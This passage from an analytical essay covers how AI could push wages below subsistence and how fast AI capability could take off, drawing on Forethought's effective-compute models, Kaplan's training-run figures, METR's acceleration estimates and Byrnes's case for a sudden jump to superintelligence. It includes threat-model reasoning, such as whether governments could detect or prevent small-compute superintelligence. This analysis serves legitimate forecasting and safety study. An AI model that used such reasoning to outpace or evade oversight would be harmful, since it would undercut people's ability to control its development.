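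According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose that in an hour an AI running on one chip can draft 10 contracts or answer 100 customer emails, while a person can draft one contract or answer 20 emails. The AI's lead is smaller in emails, so the person answers those. Each hour of the person's work frees a fifth of a chip-hour, which is worth 55 cents at $2.74 per chip-hour.

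The person still has a job, but it pays 55 cents an hour. Barnett (2025) makes the same point in general terms in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Trade benefits both sides, but that doesn't guarantee that people gain enough to buy food. Restrepo adds that a very large trading partner doesn't have to specialise. AI can do some of both kinds of work, and its costs then set the price of each.

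Scarce compute raises wages. If companies bid the price of the chip up to $50 an hour, the person answering emails would earn $10. The recent rise in H100 rents suggests scarcity is already having some effect. If one chip could match one worker hour for hour, 40 million H100s running around the clock could replace about 170 million full-time workers, or 5% of the world's workforce. If it took 1,000 chips to match one worker, they could replace only about 170,000.

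Companies would use scarce chips for the best-paid work first. If a single H100 could do everything a $120-an-hour engineer does, companies would pay far more than $2.74 an hour to rent it. The low rent suggests that one chip can't yet do the whole job, or that few companies have learned to use it that way. As more chips become available, people lose the protection that scarcity gives them, even if they are as good at their jobs as before.

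### Work that customers want a person to do

Some work has value because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sports, where spectators pay to see athletes' human struggle and achievement. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for most of what AI lacks. He imagines an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, always available and perfectly informed about the patient, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person. In his model, the "human touch" makes α larger, which raises the ceiling on the therapist's wage but doesn't remove it.

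The ceiling on wages disappears if customers won't accept AI however cheap it is. If the owners of compute always spent 5% of their income on human performers and teachers, labour's share would stay near 5%, and wages would rise with the economy. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. How much of that spending would go to human workers depends on how many customers want their doctors and teachers to be human, as they do athletes.

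AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes a related argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He thinks health care, education and the skilled trades resist automation because the work depends on context and success is hard to measure. Health care alone employs 13% of American workers. Better AI could overcome the difficulties Acemoglu describes, but a preference for people could last even if AI did the work better.

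Emulated people might not benefit from audiences' preference for human performers. If audiences accepted an emulated comedian as human, the comedian could make copies, and competition among them would push pay down towards the cost of running one. If audiences didn't, emulated comedians would have to compete with AI on price.

### Wages below the cost of living

A full-time worker on $2.74 an hour would earn about $5,700 a year, too little to live on in a rich country at today's prices. Whether such a wage could support someone in the future depends on whether food and housing become cheaper along with everything else. Barnett doubts that they will in the long run. He uses a standard formula for output:

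Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, including AI workers, and K is physical capital such as factories and roads. If production also needs land, which nobody can make more of, a and b add up to less than 1, so wages fall even if labour and capital grow together. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would halve wages. If AI workers made the labour force ten times larger while capital stayed the same, wages would fall by 60%.

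Better technology can outweigh this effect, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI. But technology can't improve forever. At 1% a year for 30,000 years, productivity would grow by a factor of 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, he expects shortages of land and energy to drive wages down.

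Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers who couldn't buy food died and labour became scarcer. AI workers don't eat, so they could keep wages below what a person needs to live, as long as those wages covered the cost of their energy and hardware. Energy efficiency matters a great deal because solar panels could compete with crops for land. On the earlier figures for sunlight, an AI that did one person's work on less than 3.7 kW would need less sunlight than the person's food. If land became scarce enough, its owners could earn more from solar panels than from crops, and food would become expensive.

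Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, summarised in Cunningham (2025), *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, output triples over 15 years while wages rise a little and then collapse once AI can do everything. In Epoch AI's GATE model, full automation comes in 2034, and wages rise dramatically before they collapse. Individual wages can also fall sharply in Restrepo's model, but workers' total pay can't drop below its level in an economy without AI, because his model has no scarce land.

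### Income from owning compute

People whose wages fell could live on income from the machines. A chip can run all 168 hours of the week, so an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour brings in about $460 a week, over four times what a person on the same hourly wage earns in 40 hours. The owner has to pay for electricity, replacement chips and other expenses out of that, and rents may fall once chip production catches up with demand.

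In 1994, Hanson similarly suggested that people hold a range of assets and perhaps sell a share of their future wages in exchange for investments. He argued that if most people owned part of the companies that lent money to emulations, they could stop working and still get richer. He also expected some people to ignore this advice and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case, he would rather tax emulations and compensate the losers than ban the technology.

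Many people own too little for this to work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, cites Larry Fink's view that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in financial markets. Fink heads the investment company BlackRock. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Barnett is broadly optimistic that investments, government support and charity could keep people comfortable even if their wages collapsed. But he warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

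## What the efficiency gap means for the speed of AI takeoff

How soon AI could push wages down depends partly on how fast it improves, especially once it can do AI research itself. Forecasters use the brain to estimate how much improvement is possible. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it has used about 10^24 FLOP by the time a person is a skilled adult, so it is possible to learn human abilities with that much computation. If an equally able AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, better software could in principle cut that computation 10,000-fold on existing chips.

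A large efficiency gap between brains and AI can support opposite forecasts. It may mean that AI has a long way to go. It may also mean that AI could improve suddenly, because a company can copy new software to all its chips in days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

### How far software, chips and factories could go

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough note for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how much further AI can progress. They measure progress in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. AI could raise effective compute by writing better software, designing better chips or building more of them.

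| Source of progress | Basis of the estimate | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|---|
| Software, up to human learning | 10^29 FLOP to train GPT-6, 10^24 for a person | 5 |
| Software, beyond human learning | Better data and learning methods | 4 to 12 |
| Chips | 200-fold within current designs, 3 million-fold near the Landauer limit | 2 to 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 300,000 times more electricity for AI | 5 |
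| Chip production with solar power in space | A billion times more again | 9 |

The 10^29 FLOP figure was a guess that extended the growth in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The two software rows add up to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. Software and chips together have room for about 19 orders of magnitude, and all three sources together have room for about 24 on Earth.

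For the upper chip figure, Davidson and colleagues assumed that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. At the Landauer limit, a chip could then do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. For production, they estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. AI could use a hundred times that share, and solar panels on Earth could capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. AI's share has since grown to about 0.9%, based on Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for all AI chips sold as of 2025. This reduces the room for growth in production to between 4.5 and 5 orders of magnitude.

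The row for software that learns more efficiently than a person is the least certain. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden break this efficiency into separate gains, the largest of which comes from data. Language models train most efficiently on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas a brain has 10^14 synapses and takes in perhaps 10^9 moments in 30 years, or one moment per 100,000 synapses. If the rule for language models also held for brains, a smaller network that learned from more data could match a person with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden allow for a gain of 10 to 100,000 times.

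The other gains are smaller. Better teaching material might give a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100, and a better learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. Studying only relevant material, exceeding the most gifted people and letting copies share their internal states might each give a factor of 3 to 10. Multiplying all the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 4 to 10 because some gains may overlap. They describe much of this as guesswork.

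Some experimental evidence supports the importance of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so the results may not carry over to models trained with millions of times more computation.

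### From distance to speed

The room left for improvement doesn't determine how quickly AI will improve. Forethought's model simulates what happens after a company has AI that can do all its research. For each human researcher, the company gets 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Its compute stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

| Input | Median | Range |
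|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves at the start | 8 | 2 to 32 |
| Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of total research effort (r) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Doublings of research speed for each doubling of researchers working in parallel (p) | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limits | 11 | 6 to 16 |

Software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11 days. After that:

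next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. With the median inputs, each takes about 3% less time at first.

The median of 1.2 is only just above the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software and raised it to about 4, mainly because better software also makes AI more capable. They then lowered it in three steps, partly because the company's stock of chips would no longer grow. Slightly different adjustments would have put the median below 1.

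Software progress accelerates only while r is above 1, and r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. With room for 11 orders of magnitude of improvement, progress would therefore accelerate for about two of them and then slow.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. In 57% of them, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years' worth did. ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. A takeoff on that scale would be much faster than any past progress in AI, but it would take months, not the days some earlier writers imagined.

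Some of the model's assumptions make takeoff look slower than it might be. For example, it assumes that companies stop buying chips, which is unlikely. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Other assumptions make takeoff look faster. The model leaves out pauses for safety tests and legal checks, and it treats AI's abilities as a single number that keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past.

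Past progress may also be a poor guide because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a new design that saves 10% in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Estimates of r that include the fourfold gain would be too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing. Davidson expects the error to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He has asked them to publish the data that would show how large the error is.

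### What smaller training runs do to the gap

Both Forethought papers assumed very large training runs, of 10^29 FLOP in the note and 10^28 in the model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported much smaller runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

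At 10^26 FLOP, the gap to a human lifetime is two orders of magnitude instead of four or five. The updated rows below are an inference from Kaplan's figure, and neither Forethought nor Anthropic has published them.

| Estimate | Training run (FLOP) | Up to human learning | Beyond human learning | Total room in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's note | 10^29 | 5 | 4 to 12 | 9 to 17 |
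| The note, updated | 10^26 | 2 | 4 to 12 | 6 to 14 |
| Forethought's model | 10^28 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| The model, updated | 10^26 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 14 |

Closer limits make the most extreme outcomes less likely. In the model, ten years of progress fit into one only if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away. If every distance in a range is equally likely, the chance that they are that far away falls from 60% to 40%. The three-year result would change less, because it requires much less room. Most of the remaining room now lies beyond human learning, where we have no measurement from the brain and the estimates are guesses.

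The inference could be wrong in either direction. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that "most" models need not include the largest ones, and guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would add half an order of magnitude to the gap. The first AI that can do all AI research may also need a bigger training run than today's models. However, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports his view that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing training data use so much of it.

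The amount of computation a person uses over a lifetime is even less certain. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. If the top of that range is correct, Claude models already learn with no more computation than a person does.

The gap looks larger when measured in energy. Over 30 years, a 20 W brain uses about 5,300 kWh. A Rubin data centre would need about 17 million kWh for 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 3,000 times as much. A factor of 100 comes from using more operations, and a factor of about 30 from using more energy per operation. Better software could quickly close the gap in operations. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, closing the gap in energy per operation would take about ten years.

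### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The smaller gap also shows how quickly companies have been using up the room for improvement in software. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心.

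Epoch AI's index of what finished models can do has not sped up nearly as much. One reason is that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with o3's 149.

The jump may also reflect OpenAI's past problems more than AI speeding up research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

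Anthropic's progress has also sped up, though by a good deal less than OpenAI's. The loss of its models fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, which is about 2.4 times as fast per year. The companies measure loss on different text, so only the change in each company's pace is comparable.

METR has also studied Anthropic's research from the inside. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible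 interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, use METR's figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but Anthropic has already said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

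If software supplies half of all progress, as Forethought's model assumes, this 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that software is improving 2.4 times as fast. That is already within the range of 2 to 32 that the model assumes for AI that does all the research. Software may therefore be nearer its limits by the time full automation arrives, and the speed-up at that point would be smaller than if it came all at once.

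*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests a different cause for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may be getting the same gain later. If so, the acceleration need not be the self-reinforcing kind that a takeoff requires.

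The forecasters' record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%. Their new forecast depends heavily on an estimated speed-up with a wide range. If the true speed-up is 1.3, most of the reason for moving the date forward disappears.

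### Why a brain near its limits would not guarantee a slow takeoff

Cannell inferred a slow takeoff from his view that the brain is close to the limits of practical hardware. His argument mainly affects Forethought's estimate for chips. If chips could improve only threefold, as he expects, that estimate would fall to half an order of magnitude, but software and production on Earth would together still have room to grow by about 18 orders of magnitude.

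*Foom & Doom 1* lists advantages that AI could have over people even if it used the brain's algorithm. Engineers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make it more interested in ideas than in status. They could also copy it, let the copies communicate far faster than people can talk, and merge what each copy has learned. None of these advantages requires a chip that uses less energy per operation than a brain does.

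The number of digital minds could matter most. At Cannell's own estimate of 1 kW per brain-sized mind, a 100-megawatt data centre could run 100,000 of them around the clock. They would work as many hours as 420,000 full-time employees, and each could be a copy of the best researcher available. The 30 GW needed to run all AI chips sold as of 2025 would support 30 million such minds. Cannell accepts that digital minds could think faster than people, but he expects their abilities to grow in line with hardware.

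If each new level of ability takes ten times as much compute, as he supposes, and software has little room left to improve, then a new level would arrive about every two and a half years with the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year. But effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with much of the growth coming from software, and Kaplan reports that algorithms have been the main source of recent gains. So far, the evidence is against a takeoff that moves only as fast as chip production.

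The opposite inference, from a wasteful brain to a rapid takeoff, has a similar weakness. A distant physical limit would let takeoff continue for longer but would not make it start any faster. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy, companies would still have to design new kinds of chip and build factories to make them. The chip technology that IBM announced in 2026 offers a 70% gain within about five years. AI could shorten the design work, but construction and testing would still take time.

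The efficiency that matters most in the short run is therefore how much computation a system needs to learn, which estimates of the energy a synapse or transistor uses do not measure.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the gap between AI and the brain could close in one step. He does not expect language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks they lack a fairly simple learning algorithm that the brain has, and that researchers will eventually find it.

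His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million similar repeating units. The cortex did not evolve for building computers or rockets, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented both. He thinks these facts, along with the small size of the genome, suggest that the algorithm is compact enough for a small team to write.

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn mostly by working things out for itself, not by imitating human text. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach a skilled human level, but little more to go far beyond it. Language models start from what people have written, which makes them useful early on but, in his view, limits how far they can go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like AI would look unimpressive until it was nearly as capable as people, so almost nobody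 would be using it before it overtook humans.

He guesses that moving from the first clearly useful version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions in *AI 2027*. The transition might take two years or happen within a single training run. It would not depend on AI improving itself, although self-improvement could shorten it further.

Training would take very little computation by current standards. If one RTX 4090 can match a person, as Byrnes estimates, thirty years of learning takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. He expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require about 800 cards if the AI needed as much experience as a person does. Tens of thousands of groups could then build superintelligence, and governments could not prevent it by watching large data centres.

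If a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would cut the computation of a 10^26 FLOP training run roughly 100-fold. With Byrnes's lower estimates for the brain, of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, the cut would be 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Across these estimates, a single discovery would equal two to four years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year. The jump would be larger if the algorithm could also do things that language models couldn't do with any amount of compute, as Byrnes believes.

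One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes grants that technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. But AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which weakens his claim that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

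Language models might therefore discover the brain-like algorithm themselves or make it unnecessary. Byrnes doubts that they will discover it, but isn't sure it would matter, because the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. It does matter for the speed of takeoff, because if AI already does most research when the algorithm appears, the jump starts from a higher level of ability and the new system has strong competitors.

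Another objection draws on Paul Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff. Weak AI can also be copied, sped up and run at scale, so companies would use these abilities early to make up for its other faults. By the time AI matched people, they would have used up much of the advantage. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that takes years to remove, and he can't see what that would be for brain-like AI. Data and compute have been such bottlenecks for language models, but he argues that they would not be for an algorithm that needs little of either.

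That reply depends on the algorithm needing little compute. The evidence for this is the brain, and Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's compute depends on how many synapses he thinks it has and how often he thinks they receive spikes. If Cannell is right about memory traffic, one brain-sized mind needs about 100 such cards, and 30 years of its experience takes about 100 times as many card-hours as Byrnes allows. Training it in two weeks would then take some 80,000 cards. A large company could afford that, but most of the groups Byrnes worries about could not, and governments could find a cluster of that size much more easily.
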